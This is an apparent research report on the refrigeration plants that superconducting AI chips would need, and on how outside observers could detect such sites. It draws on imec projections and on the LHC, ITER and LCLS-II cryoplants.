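# Observable signatures of cryogenic facilities for superconducting AI computing

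## What superconducting computers are and how AI sites are spotted from outside

A superconducting computer does its arithmetic in circuits that conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Engineers have pursued the idea for decades (IBM ran a large project until 1983) without producing a machine that could compete with ordinary silicon, partly because silicon kept improving and partly because refrigeration offset much of the energy saving. AI's growing electricity use has revived interest. Several developers now design superconducting chips for AI data centers and expect them to need a small fraction of the electricity that current chips use for the same work. The chips run only near 4 kelvin (about −269 °C), so every such machine needs a refrigerator that can reach and hold that temperature.

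The prospect of superconducting AI computing matters to governments, researchers, journalists and others who try to find large AI sites and judge their capacity from outside. They rely on signatures, meaning anything an outsider can observe or trace that helps show what a facility does. The strongest signatures of an AI site today come from the electricity it uses and the heat it gives off, and superconducting chips would weaken both. The refrigeration would leave signatures of its own, such as compressors, helium tanks and deliveries. As of December 2026, no public evidence points to a superconducting AI data center anywhere. Any description of how such a site would look therefore relies on developers' projections and on the refrigeration plants that laboratories run for other purposes.

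### How a Josephson junction switches

Conventional processors use much of their power to move information around the chip and less to perform the operations themselves, according to a June 2024 account by imec, a Belgian chip research institute that has built superconducting components since 2022. Ordinary wires resist current and lose energy as heat, while superconducting wires lose almost none, even at very high frequencies, so moving a bit through them takes very little energy.

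Without resistance, superconducting circuits also can't represent a bit in the usual way, as a high or low voltage, so they use magnetism instead. A closed loop of superconductor admits magnetic flux only in whole multiples of a fixed amount, the flux quantum, which is about 2×10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds. A loop that holds one quantum keeps it indefinitely without power, so it can serve as a memory.

A circuit changes the state of a loop with a switch called a Josephson junction, which is two superconductors with a thin barrier between them. Up to a certain critical current, current crosses the barrier with no voltage. Above it, the junction emits a voltage pulse about a millivolt high and one or two picoseconds (trillionths of a second) long, and one flux quantum slips through. The pulse's area, voltage multiplied by time, always equals the flux quantum. That area multiplied by the current is the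 energy that the switch turns into heat. With a critical current of around ten microamperes, this is 2×10⁻²⁰ joules, the figure imec gives. Such circuits are called superconducting digital logic, and they process ordinary ones and zeros, not the qubits of a quantum computer.

*A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, all at imec, 2024) describes a process that fits 400 million junctions on a square centimeter and a clock that runs at 30 gigahertz. By a rough calculation, if every junction switched once per clock cycle, the chip would give off about a quarter of a watt per square centimeter, compared with several tens of watts for a current AI chip. This comparison somewhat favors the superconducting chip because it leaves out losses in power delivery and in the links to memory, and because transistors pack about 40 times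 more densely than junctions. The superconducting chip's faster clock, 30 gigahertz against about 2, makes up for much of the difference in density.

Developers' estimates of the energy advantage vary widely. Kundu and colleagues cite on-chip power 100 times lower, while *From SFQ to Quantum Sensing* (Rouse, 2026), a set of slides on imec's program, claims a reduction of more than 1,000 times in the energy of a single switching event. The estimates differ partly because the first covers a whole working chip and the second covers only a single switch. Neither estimate includes the energy used by the refrigerator.

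### Why the processor sits at 4 K and the memory at 77 K

A superconducting chip's material sets the upper limit on its operating temperature. Niobium, the metal in most superconducting circuits so far, loses its resistance below a critical temperature of about 9 K. Niobium titanium nitride, the compound that imec uses instead, has a critical temperature above 13 K, according to Rouse. A chip cannot run right at its critical temperature, because the current that a superconductor can carry without resistance falls to zero as the temperature approaches that point. A common rule of thumb is to stay at or below about half the critical temperature.

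Thermal noise is a second reason to keep the circuits cold, and it would remain even if someone found a better superconductor. Heat randomly disturbs every circuit, with a typical energy equal to Boltzmann's constant multiplied by the temperature. At 4 K that is about 6×10⁻²³ joules, and a junction's pulse has roughly 350 times as much energy. At room temperature the same pulse would have only about five times the energy of the noise, and junctions would constantly flip by accident. Engineers could enlarge the pulse to compensate, but they would lose much of the energy saving, so even a room-temperature superconductor would not make logic this efficient at room temperature. Kundu and colleagues likewise write that the switching energy depends on thermal noise, whereas in transistors it depends on the generation of the manufacturing process.

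The target of about 4 K also suits the available refrigeration, because liquid helium boils at 4.2 K at atmospheric pressure and laboratories have used it for a century. Every other substance freezes well above that temperature, so helium is the only practical working fluid for the coldest stage. A site full of superconducting processors would therefore have to hold some helium.

Memory is the technology's main weakness. In imec's design, a superconducting memory cell needs eight junctions and takes up 1.86 square micrometers, nearly 90 times the 0.021 that the equivalent silicon cell takes up. Such cells can serve as small, very fast caches next to the processor, but storing the terabytes of a large AI model in them would take an impractical amount of chip area. Kundu and colleagues therefore keep the main memory in DRAM, the standard memory of today's computers, and place it at 77 K, the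 boiling point of liquid nitrogen. They use standard, unmodified packages, with 2 terabytes for each blade of 64 processors.

Keeping the DRAM at 77 K is a compromise. DRAM uses less power when cold, but it still gives off far more heat than the superconducting logic, and removing a watt of heat takes much less electricity at 77 K than at 4 K. Putting the memory on the 4 K stage would overload the refrigerator. Leaving it at room temperature would lengthen the path to the processors and let more heat leak in along the wires. Even at 77 K, some heat would leak in this way. The design runs 20,000 wires toward the processors and 10,000 back, part of the way in copper over a glass bridge, and copper conducts heat well. The 4 K refrigerator would have to remove that heat, but Kundu and colleagues leave the power breakdown to future work, so it is unclear how much of the refrigerator's work this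 would take.

A superconducting computer of this kind has two cold stages that could each leave traces. The processors need helium equipment, and the memory needs either liquid nitrogen or another refrigerator.

### The hardware in December 2026

imec has made the parts. In its 2024 account it reported wires 50 nanometers wide that superconduct up to 14 K, along with Josephson junctions and capacitors, in the same kind of factory that makes ordinary chips. By October 2025, when Rouse presented the program's status in Yokohama, imec had demonstrated three levels of wiring together with junctions and capacitors that met its specifications. Other groups had earlier built small superconducting processors that handle 8 or 16 bits at a time. What imec has not shown is an AI processor, let alone a system.

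The figures that make the technology attractive for AI come from models. imec projects that a stack of 100 boards, about the size of a shoe box, could perform 20 exaFLOPS, or 20 billion billion operations a second, at 16-bit precision. The stack would have a cold load (the heat the refrigerator must remove at the operating temperature) of 1 kilowatt, and the whole system would draw the equivalent of 500 kilowatts at room temperature. imec expects superconducting systems to become more efficient than conventional ones only somewhere between tens and hundreds of petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is a thousandth of an exaFLOPS), because the refrigerator's overhead is proportionally smaller on a larger machine. It says commercial coolers the size of three server racks could handle systems at those smaller scales, but gives no size for the refrigerator of the 20-exaFLOPS stack.

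Kundu and colleagues modeled one such board. They estimate that its 64 processors would train AI models 3.5 to 4.4 times faster than the same number of Nvidia's H100 chips, and run finished models 9 to 11 times faster, mostly because data moves faster. These estimates are calculated from the measured properties of single components, and they assume much that nobody at imec has yet built. For example, the design has 16 levels of wiring, while the schedule that Rouse showed reaches five to seven by about 2030. The junction count also looks optimistic. Each processor has more than 400,000 arithmetic units of about 8,000 junctions each, or some 3.2 billion junctions, but at the stated density its 144 square millimeters would hold fewer than 600 million. Several stacked layers of logic could close the gap, but the paper does not explain whether the design uses them.

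Two scientists who led much of this work, Anna Herr and Quentin Herr, are now at Snowcap Compute, a startup in Palo Alto. When it launched in June 2025, the company announced $23 million in funding and said its market was data centers for AI, quantum and high-performance computing. Reuters' *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* reported at the time that the company planned a first basic chip by the end of 2026 and full systems later. No public announcement of that chip seems to have appeared by December 2026. The company has published little about cooling, and the only available description is a directory entry, Deep Tech Week's *Snowcap Compute*, which gives an operating temperature of 4.5 K and the type of helium cooling that quantum computers already use. The entry is weak evidence because it comes from an event organizer, but the temperature agrees with imec's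 design.

The most recent result comes from a different branch of the technology. In October 2026 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, announced that it had run AI algorithms on a superconducting chip from Great Sky, a company founded in late 2024. The trade site ExecutiveGov (2026) describes three tasks related to controlling the hot plasma inside a tokamak, a type of fusion machine. In two, the chip sorted anomalies and forecast disruptions in measurements from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, keeping up with a million samples a second. In the third, it predicted an instability in simulated data. The DIII-D measurements were recordings, so the chip has not yet helped to control a live plasma. The team plans to show a version with a neural network ten times larger in early 2027 and install it at DIII-D later that year.

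Great Sky's chip is real AI hardware, but an observer can learn little from it about how a data center of imec's type would work, because its circuits physically behave like neurons and synapses and exchange pulses of light, while imec and Snowcap compute digitally. Superconducting digital logic does control the qubits in one working machine, a five-qubit quantum computer that the company SEEQC reported in March 2026. Scaling up from such small circuits is difficult for reasons largely unrelated to refrigeration. *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* (2026) warns that large numbers of junctions complicate manufacturing yield and testing.

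imec has components and models, Snowcap has a plan, and Great Sky has a chip that has processed recorded and simulated data, but none of these is a data center.

### How outsiders find AI sites today

A large conventional AI site is hard to hide. It needs high-voltage lines, a substation and rows of backup generators, and sometimes has gas turbines on the premises. Requests for grid connections often end up in public records. Chillers, fans and cooling towers fill its roofs and yards, and analysts already count them in satellite images to estimate a site's power. Waste heat leaves as warm air or water vapor, and thermal cameras can detect it. Construction involves earthworks, permits, local tax agreements and hundreds of workers. Purchases of AI chips, transformers and generators may leave traces with suppliers, customs offices and in company accounts.

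Most of these signs depend on how much electricity a data center uses. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the size of the substation, the number of fans and the warmth of the exhaust rise and fall together. A technology that cuts electricity use therefore weakens all three signs. Construction and purchases would shrink less predictably, and the orders would go to different suppliers.

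It is uncertain how much superconducting chips would cut electricity use. Reuters reports Snowcap's claim that its chips will deliver about 25 times more performance per watt than today's best, including cooling. imec claims a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency without saying whether that includes cooling. It may not, because imec's modeled system would deliver 20 exaFLOPS from 500 kilowatts, or 40 trillion operations per second per watt. An H100, rated at 700 watts, peaks at about 1.4 trillion per watt, so the gain is a little under 30 times, close to Snowcap's figure. Newer chips than the H100 do better per watt, which narrows the gap further. Twenty-five is therefore the more believable figure for electricity at the site boundary, though it is still a developer's projection for hardware that does not exist.

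If the claims are right, work that now needs 100 megawatts would need between 1 and 4. But an operator might use the efficiency to do more computing rather than to draw less power. Snowcap's chief executive, Michael Lafferty, told Reuters, "Power (efficiency) is nice, but performance sells." A company with a 40-megawatt grid connection could keep it and do 25 times more computing. The power and heat signs would then remain, but an observer who judged the site's computing capacity from the size of its substation would underestimate it by a factor of 25.

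In either case, the observer would need some sign of the cooling itself. Superconducting chips remove some of the usual signs of an AI site, and the question is whether the refrigerators, helium and nitrogen they require add enough new ones to compensate. A sign's usefulness depends on its distinctiveness as well as its size. Physics laboratories, industrial gas plants and quantum computers also use very cold helium, so any sign they share with an AI site is much less useful. The first step is to establish how much machinery it takes to remove a kilowatt of heat at 4 K.

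## From chip heat to refrigeration power

A refrigerator that holds something at 4 K uses hundreds of watts of electricity for each watt of heat it removes. This ratio, called specific power and written as W/W, determines the size of a superconducting computer's cooling plant and how much energy the chips save once cooling is included. A chip that gives off 300 times less heat per operation than a conventional one saves no energy if its refrigerator needs 300 W/W.

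### The thermodynamic minimum

Part of this cost is unavoidable. A refrigerator takes an amount of heat Q_cold from a place at temperature T_cold, uses an amount of work W, and releases heat Q_warm into surroundings at temperature T_warm. Energy is conserved, so Q_warm equals Q_cold plus W. The second law of thermodynamics adds that the entropy released on the warm side must at least match the entropy taken from the cold side, where entropy is heat divided by temperature. So Q_warm/T_warm can't be less than Q_cold/T_cold. Combining the two conditions gives the smallest possible specific power, known as the Carnot limit:

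W / Q_cold ≥ (T_warm − T_cold) / T_cold

Removing 1 W of heat at 4.5 K and rejecting it to a room at 300 K takes at least 295.5/4.5, or about 66 W, of power. Large helium refrigerators are usually rated at 4.5 K, and eeNews Europe's *Snowcap raises 23m for super cooled computing* gives the same operating temperature for Snowcap's chips.

The cold temperature matters most because the formula divides by it. The Carnot limit is 166 W/W at 1.8 K, 14 at 20 K and only 2.9 at 77 K, according to *LHC Cryogenics design and operation*, slides by Claudet, who led the cryogenics operation team at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). At this limit, removing a watt of heat at 77 K takes about a twenty-third as much power as at 4.5 K. The warm temperature matters much less, since a site in a cold climate that released its heat at 280 K would lower the limit at 4.5 K only from 66 to 61 W/W.

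### What the LHC's refrigerators achieve

No real refrigerator reaches the Carnot limit. Compressors waste much of their power as heat, and the turbines and heat exchangers add further losses. The best evidence of what large machines can do comes from the LHC, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, whose superconducting magnets need the largest helium refrigeration system of its kind. CERN Courier's *The challenge of keeping cool* (2013) gives the system's electrical input as 32 megawatts and its cooling capacity as 144 kilowatts at 4.5 K. Its specific power is therefore about 222 W/W, or roughly 30 percent of Carnot efficiency.

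The 144 kilowatts includes cooling for thermal shields at 50 to 75 K and other parts between 4.6 and 20 K, which engineers convert into the equivalent amount of 4.5 K cooling, meaning the amount that would take the same ideal work. Claudet gives almost the same efficiency for a single unit. Each of the eight refrigerators draws 4.2 megawatts and provides 18 kilowatts of equivalent cooling, or about 230 watts of input power per watt of cooling.

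A helium refrigerator's efficiency relative to the Carnot limit increases with its size and hardly depends on its temperature. Claudet sums this up as "The largest possible the best!" Efficiency falls when a refrigerator runs well below its capacity. CERN found that in half of the LHC one refrigerator could do the work of two, so it shut down the others. By 2011 the cryogenic system used about 25 of its 40 installed megawatts, a total that includes the extra machines that cool the magnets below 2 K. A site's equipment can therefore be much larger than its heat load requires, so estimating its computing from the equipment can give too high a figure.

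imec's projections assume a less efficient refrigerator than CERN's. Its modeled system removes 1 kilowatt of heat with 500 kilowatts of electricity, so imec assumes 500 W/W, or about 13 percent of the ideal. That is reasonable for a machine with less than a hundredth of the LHC's capacity, and it is more cautious than imec's earlier work. Herr and Herr (2021), in *Superconducting Digital Computing*, a presentation by the two scientists who later joined Snowcap, assumed 325 W/W for a system of the same computing power. They also showed how strongly the figure depends on scale: 5,500 W/W for a machine of 10 petaFLOPS, 450 at 500 petaFLOPS and 250 at 100 exaFLOPS.

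The rest of the report uses 222 and 500 W/W as its range for central plants. Smaller coolers can do much worse than 500.

### What makes up the cold load

The cold load is the other half of the calculation, and nobody has measured it for a superconducting AI system. Its most obvious part is the heat from the junctions. Twenty exaFLOPS is about 10¹⁹ multiply-and-add steps a second, since each step counts as two operations. If all of the roughly 8,000 junctions in an arithmetic unit switched once per step, at 2×10⁻²⁰ joules each, the arithmetic would give off about 1.6 kilowatts, or 0.8 kilowatts if half of them switched. Either way, arithmetic would take up most or all of imec's 1 kilowatt, leaving little or no capacity to remove other heat.

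The switching energy is also uncertain. *System Modeling for Advanced AI Superconducting Hardware* (Malavipathirana and Perumkunnil, 2025) gives 2×10⁻¹⁹ joules, ten times the value in imec's 2024 article. The slides don't explain the higher value, which would fit junctions that carry ten times the current but could also be an error. If it is right, the arithmetic operations would give off 8 to 16 kilowatts of heat.

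Chips also lose energy in the circuits that feed them power. Herr and Herr target 89 percent efficiency in power delivery, so a design that met the target would still turn about a tenth of its power into heat on the way to the junctions. Older kinds of superconducting logic lose far more, because they feed every junction through a resistor that gives off heat whether or not the junction switches.

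Heat also leaks in from outside along wires, supports and the walls of the vacuum vessel. Published dimensions allow an estimate only for the wires between the processors and the memory. In the design by Kundu and colleagues, the 30,000 wires have a combined cross-section of about 0.37 square millimeters, and each has a 30-millimeter length of copper. With the conductivity of ordinary bulk copper, they would carry a little under 1 watt per board from 77 K to 4 K. A stack of 100 boards would take in less than 100 watts through these wires, a tolerable addition to 1 kilowatt.

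That estimate may be much too low, because the wires would have to carry more data than the stated design allows. At 1 gigabit a second each, 30,000 wires carry 30 terabits a second, but the paper gives the link's bandwidth as 30 terabytes a second, eight times as much. The speed-ups that Kundu and colleagues report also assume 16 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth for each processor, about 34 times what the baseline link provides. If designers added copper wires of the same kind to get the extra bandwidth, the heat leak could exceed the heat from the processors. They could instead run each wire faster, but that would take more power at both ends.

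The links to room temperature are even less settled. Malavipathirana and Perumkunnil place optical modulators, which turn electrical signals into light, on the 77 K stage in their layout, presumably because glass fiber conducts much less heat than copper. In *Superconducting Array of Arrays for Acceleration of Transformers*, Perumkunnil, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2024) list the connections to memory and to room temperature among the matters that still need investigating before anyone can build a feasible machine.

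Distributing the cooling also wastes some of the refrigerator's work. According to Claudet's slides, only about 70 percent of the useful work that the LHC's refrigerators deliver reaches the parts that need cooling. Most of the rest is lost to pressure drops, valves and the mixing of helium at different temperatures along 3.3-kilometer sectors. A computer hall would have much shorter pipes and should lose less.

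The memory at 77 K needs its own refrigeration. At 30 percent of ideal efficiency, removing a watt there takes about 10 watts of electricity. Reading or writing a bit in today's DRAM takes a few picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so at the full 30 terabytes a second, one board's memory would give off about a kilowatt, and 100 boards about 100 kilowatts. Cooling them would take roughly a megawatt, twice what imec projects for the entire system. The true figure should be lower, because DRAM uses less power when cold and would not always run at full speed. Even so, imec's total is exactly 500 times the 4 K load, which appears to leave no room for the memory.

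Electronics at room temperature add nothing to the cold load but still use electricity. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) finds that in systems with superconducting chips that imitate neurons, the coolers, shielding, power distribution and room-temperature electronics use far more energy than the junctions do.

### Three reference cases

The rest of the report applies these figures to three hypothetical sites. The small case is imec's modeled system by itself, with 20 exaFLOPS of computing, 0.5 megawatts of electricity and a cold load of 1 kilowatt.

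The small case uses little electricity but has substantial computing power. An H100 peaks at just under 1 petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so 20 exaFLOPS equals the peak of about 20,000 H100s. Each H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and building cooling, so a conventional site with the same peak would need about 28 megawatts.

The medium and large cases are both estimates of the electricity a superconducting site would need to do the same computing as a conventional site that uses 1 gigawatt. The medium case divides that 1 gigawatt by imec's claimed gain of 100, which gives 10 megawatts. The large case divides it by the gain of 25, with cooling included, that Snowcap claimed to Reuters, which gives 40 megawatts.

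imec's modeled system provides a rough check. A gigawatt would run about 700,000 H100s, with a combined peak of around 700 exaFLOPS. At 20 exaFLOPS for each half megawatt, superconducting machines would need about 18 megawatts to match that peak, which falls between the medium and the large case.

Dividing a site's electricity by the specific power of its refrigerators gives the cold load:

| Case | Basis | Total electricity | Cold load at 500 W/W | Cold load at 222 W/W | Compared with the LHC's 144 kW |
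|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | One modeled imec system | 0.5 MW | 1 kW | not used | under 1% |
| Medium | 1 GW divided by 100 | 10 MW | 20 kW | 45 kW | 14–31% |
| Large | 1 GW divided by 25 | 40 MW | 80 kW | 180 kW | 56–125% |

In the medium case the site would need the capacity of one to three of the LHC's 18-kilowatt refrigerators. In the large case it would need five to ten, so its cooling system would be on the scale of the LHC's.

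The calculation assumes that all the electricity in the medium and large cases goes to the 4 K refrigerators, so the cold loads are upper bounds for that electricity use. A real site would also power its memory, the refrigeration for that memory, network equipment, storage, pumps and lights. If these took half the electricity, the cold loads would halve, to 10–22 kilowatts in the medium case and 40–90 kilowatts in the large one. The bounds don't limit installed refrigeration capacity, because an operator that wanted spare refrigerators in case of a breakdown would install more than the cold load required, as CERN did.

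### Where the factors of 100 and 25 come from

The medium and large cases are only as reliable as the two claims they are based on, both made by developers. Malavipathirana and Perumkunnil still cited imec's claim of a hundredfold saving in September 2025.

The 2021 presentation by Herr and Herr best shows how imec calculated its gain over Nvidia's hardware. It lists the refrigerator's specific power and the resulting gain at five scales. The gain was 124 times at 325 W/W and 160 times at 250 W/W. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 40,000 at every scale except the smallest, where rounding makes it slightly lower. So Herr and Herr assumed that superconducting hardware gives off about 40,000 times less heat per operation than Nvidia's, then divided that advantage by the refrigerator's specific power. At imec's newer figure of 500 W/W, the same calculation would give a gain of 80 times.

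The hundredfold claim therefore includes cooling, at least in this version, but it depends on an old comparison. Herr and Herr's reference chip, Nvidia's A100, came out in 2020 and performs about 0.8 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt. Their gain of 80 falls to about 45 against the H100, which performs 1.4 trillion. Perumkunnil and colleagues claim a gain of about 100 for a machine that performs more than 50 trillion operations per second per watt, which implies that the conventional system performs only about 0.5 trillion. The gain would be about 35 against an H100 by itself.

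Some figures also mix different ways of counting. imec says that its modeled system performs more than 100 trillion operations per watt, well above the 40 trillion calculated from its own totals. The higher figure requires counting 8-bit operations, including those the chip skips because they involve a zero, which brings the total to 80 exaFLOPS. Counting this way also roughly quadruples the H100's score, so the gain over the H100 stays the same.

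Comparing imec's whole system with bare GPUs is also somewhat unfair to imec, because GPUs need servers, networks and cooling too. Measured against the 1.4 kilowatts that a whole site uses per H100, imec's system is about 57 times better. But imec's total may leave out memory and networking, which the 1.4 kilowatts includes, so the true gain could be higher or lower.

Snowcap's 25 is harder to examine, because the company has not published a calculation that shows which conventional chip, workload or refrigerator it assumed.

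Cooling can cancel a superconducting chip's efficiency advantage. In *Programmable superconducting neuron with dual-timescale plasticity for ultra-efficient neuromorphic computing*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured a small chip whose circuits imitate neurons and projected the efficiency of a larger version. Without counting the power used for cooling, the larger version would be 144 times as efficient as the best conventional chip in their comparison. If cooling took 300 watts for each watt of heat removed, it would be only about two thirds as efficient as that chip. Wang and colleagues call the figure of 300 deliberately exaggerated, but it lies between what the LHC achieves and what imec assumes, and it is probably far too low for a chip that gives off about 25 milliwatts. They project a 19-fold advantage with cooling included, but only for a redesigned circuit that avoids the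 constant heat of the resistors.

### If the gain is only fivefold

A sound claim can become outdated as GPUs improve. The efficiency of Nvidia's GPUs rose about 1.8 times from the A100 to the H100, and three more steps of that size would reduce a 25-fold advantage to about fourfold. Snowcap compared its design with the best chips of mid-2025, but its full systems are not yet available. Reuters noted that Nvidia's next large server, Rubin Ultra, was due in 2027. Superconducting chips might improve too, but they must reach production first.

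An independent simulation also showed a fivefold gain for part of a machine. *Superconducting Microprocessors?*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, described a prototype processor that used 80 times less energy than its semiconductor counterpart, even with cooling. Its circuits used adiabatic logic, which switches more slowly than imec's and wastes even less energy. In *Zeptojoule Computing*, a doctoral defense at MIT, Blackburn examined how much of a similar advantage, about 100 times for individual devices, would remain in a full AI accelerator. A simulated array of arithmetic units used only 5 times less energy than an identical conventional design, because access to the main memory dominated the energy use. Better-balanced designs saved more. One used at least 15.7 times less energy when the AI model GPT-3 processed a prompt, and Blackburn sees a path to 88 times.

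Suppose a share f of a conventional machine's energy goes to work that superconducting hardware does g times more efficiently, and the rest stays the same. The overall efficiency gain is then 1 / (1 − f + f/g). If g is 100, the overall gain is only about 5 when 19 percent of the original energy use is unchanged. A gain of 25 requires the unchanged share to be no more than about 3 percent.

With a fivefold gain, the superconducting equivalent of a 1-gigawatt site would use 200 megawatts. Its power lines, substation and waste heat would be like those of a large data center, but the size of its cryoplant would depend on why the gain was so small. If the chips and their cold wiring gave off more heat than developers expect, most of the electricity would go to the 4 K refrigerators. The cold load could reach 400 to 900 kilowatts, or about three to six times the capacity of the LHC's system. If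 memory and room-temperature equipment limited the gain, as in Blackburn's model, they would use about 190 of the 200 megawatts, and only 8 would go to the cold processors. The cold load would then be 16 to 36 kilowatts, slightly less than in the medium case, even though the site would use 20 times as much electricity.

An operator would have less reason to build either version. CERN compared refrigerator bids on the purchase price plus ten years of electricity, and Claudet reports that the two came to similar amounts. If the same held for a data center, buying the refrigerators would cost about as much as running them for a decade, which would offset part of the value of a fivefold saving in electricity.

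## What a central helium cryoplant looks like on the ground

Cooling the medium or large reference case would take the capacity of one to ten of the LHC's main refrigerators, each of which fills several buildings and a yard. Such a central plant, called a cryoplant, has compressors, a cold box, storage tanks and equipment that gets rid of heat. The closest working counterparts to a superconducting computer's cryoplant cool the LHC, the ITER fusion reactor in southern France, and LCLS-II, an X-ray laser at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California.

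### Around the helium loop

The helium in a refrigerator travels in a closed loop. Compressors squeeze the gas at room temperature, and water carries off the resulting heat. The gas then enters the cold box, an insulated vessel where it cools to about 4.5 K. Heat exchangers in the cold box transfer heat from the incoming gas to the cold gas returning from the load. They only reuse existing cold, so the refrigerator also sends part of the flow through turbines, where the gas expands, drives a wheel and loses energy. At the cold end, the rest of the gas drops in pressure through a valve and partly turns to liquid. The valve can't provide all the cooling because helium warms slightly when it expands through a valve, unless it is already below roughly 45 K.

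The compressors are the heaviest machinery. According to *LHC refrigerators at 4.5K*, a page by CERN engineer Bradu, five of them raise 1.6 kilograms of helium a second from 1 bar to 19 bar. They must be large because that much helium takes up about 10 cubic meters at room temperature and 1 bar. They are screw compressors, in which two meshing rotors trap and squeeze the gas while oil seals the gaps. *Large Cryogenic Helium Refrigeration System for the LHC* (Lebrun, 2003) describes three machines working side by side in the first stage and two in the second. The compressor station of one LHC refrigerator weighs 100 tonnes and rests on 120 tonnes of concrete, according to SOE, a British engineering society.

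All three sites keep their compressors indoors. CERN's are in soundproofed halls because the machines are loud. The newest of these halls, built for an LHC upgrade, is 56 meters long, 16 wide and 10.9 high (Tavian, Battistin and colleagues, 2020, *Technical infrastructure*). From outside, it would look like a concrete box covering about 900 square meters.

The helium leaves the compressors mixed with oil, which would freeze in the cold box and block it. At the LHC, according to Lebrun, separators remove most of the oil after each stage, three filters in a row merge the remaining mist into drops that drain away, and a bed of charcoal catches the oil vapor. At LCLS-II this equipment stands outdoors on a concrete slab beside the building (Pflueckhahn, Fauve and colleagues, 2022, *LCLS-II helium cryoplant and cryo distribution system installation*). It looks like a group of upright steel vessels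 joined by pipes, as at a small chemical plant.

Nearly all the electricity that drives the compressors ends up as heat in cooling water. Claudet and Tavian (2017), in *Cryogenics for the HL-LHC*, planned on 540 cubic meters of water an hour for a 4.6-megawatt compressor station. Cooling towers release the heat to the air, so a large cryoplant needs them much as a conventional data center does.

An LHC cold box contains ten heat exchangers and ten turbines and weighs about 100 tonnes. Lebrun notes that the French company Air Liquide stood the heat exchangers upright, giving its vessel an L shape, while its Swiss competitor Linde laid most of them flat in a plain cylinder that is easier to transport. For the LHC upgrade, Linde is supplying surface cold boxes 14 meters long and 3.5 meters across, according to the trade site Cooling Post. ITER's three cold boxes are larger, each measuring 21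 meters by 4.2 meters and weighing 135 tonnes, according to *Air Liquide Designing Cryogenic System for ITER* (Cold Facts, 2016).

ITER keeps its helium cold boxes in a hall. LCLS-II splits each cold box in two. The upright upper part stands outdoors on a slab and cools the helium to 80 K, and the horizontal lower part sits indoors and cools it to 4.5 K. CERN has surface cold boxes for its four newer LHC refrigerators but put the lower sections of four older ones underground to be close to the accelerator.

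Liquid nitrogen often does some of the cooling above 80 K, and a plant that uses it needs nitrogen tanks. LCLS-II uses nitrogen continuously. The LHC's refrigerators use it only to cool the magnets down from room temperature, which takes up to 1,260 tonnes for one eighth of the ring, according to *Cryogenic system* (2008).

Vacuum-insulated pipes carry the helium from the cold box to whatever needs cooling. The LCLS-II lines are about 260 meters long and enclose six pipes in one vacuum shell, with a copper shield and layers of reflective insulation to limit heating. Boiling helium absorbs only about 20 joules per gram, so a computer stack that gives off 1 kilowatt would boil about 50 grams a second. A narrow pipe could supply this flow, which is less than half a liter of liquid a second. The vapor then returns through the heat exchangers, warms to room temperature and reaches the compressors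 again at about 1 bar.

### An LHC surface site

The LHC's refrigerators stand at five surface sites, which CERN calls cryogenic islands, around its 27-kilometer ring. At ground level, each site has a compressor hall, an electrical substation, cooling towers and storage for helium and nitrogen. The island at Point 18, which some papers write as Point 1.8, has one refrigerator with 18 kilowatts of cooling power at 4.5 K, close to the low end of the medium case.

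The largest visible feature of a central helium cryoplant is its tank yard. A CERN slide lists 3,000 cubic meters of helium gas at 2 megapascals (20 bar), 240 cubic meters of liquid helium and 100 cubic meters of liquid nitrogen. The gas is in twelve horizontal steel cylinders, each 28 meters long and 3.5 meters in diameter (Barranco-Luque and Tavian, 2000, *Gaseous Helium Storage and Management in the Cryogenic System for the LHC*). The cylinders cover nearly 1,200 square meters, not counting the gaps between them.

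Together the twelve hold 9.1 tonnes of helium. According to CERN's *Giants for cryogenics*, two 128,000-liter liquid helium tanks at the same site hold 28 tonnes. Liquid storage is far more compact, but heat leaking into the tanks constantly boils off some of the helium, which the plant has to liquefy again. Barranco-Luque and Tavian give that as a reason for storing gas at medium pressure.

The LHC upgrade is adding two new plants, at Points 1 and 5. Each will provide 14 kilowatts of cooling at 4.5 K, according to Monneret's *HL-LHC Helium cryogenic plants enters installation phase*. Tavian and colleagues report that, besides the compressor hall, each site has a cooling-tower building of 19 by 18 meters, an electrical building of about 30 by 10 meters, and two buildings that mainly serve the tunnels below. A computer site would not need those two, but it would need space for the cold box,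 for which Claudet and Tavian allowed 30 by 10 meters with a height of 12 meters. The computer site's cooling buildings would cover about 1,850 square meters.

CERN put the cooling towers and their pumps inside a concrete building. Outdoors, there are concrete platforms for helium and nitrogen tanks. Point 5 has a new outdoor substation with a 38 megavolt-ampere transformer, which also feeds other new equipment. The two helium tanks at each site are the same size as those at Point 18. A photograph with CERN's *HiLumi News* shows them as large white cylinders. They travelled from Portugal by road under escort, which took more than eight days.

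### ITER and LCLS-II

ITER's plant is a good match for the large case. Its three helium refrigerators provide 75 kilowatts at 4.5 K, just under the large case's lower figure of 80, and the whole cryoplant needs 35 megawatts of electricity, according to ITER's *As cold as it gets*. It also has two nitrogen refrigerators with a capacity of 1,300 kilowatts at 80 K, the kind of equipment that could cool a computer's memory. The helium plant was commissioned in 2025 and the nitrogen plant in 2026, according to chemXplore's *Air Liquide*, a trade-site report that relies on the supplier.

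The ITER plant covers 8,000 square meters, about the size of a soccer field. ITER's *Cryoplant* divides this into a compressor hall of 3,400 square meters, a cold-box hall of 2,000 and an outdoor yard of 2,600. The two halls form a single building 120 meters long, 45 wide and 20 high. It holds 18 helium compressors of about 25 tonnes each. Each compressor sits on its own concrete pad, separated from the floor to keep vibration from spreading, according to Fusion for Energy's *The Cryoplant Buildings stand ready to cool ITER*. The building has grey cladding, and its most unusual external feature is a 130-meter bridge that carries the cold pipes to the reactor building at a height of 13 meters. A computer site could avoid such a bridge by placing the computers next to the cold boxes.

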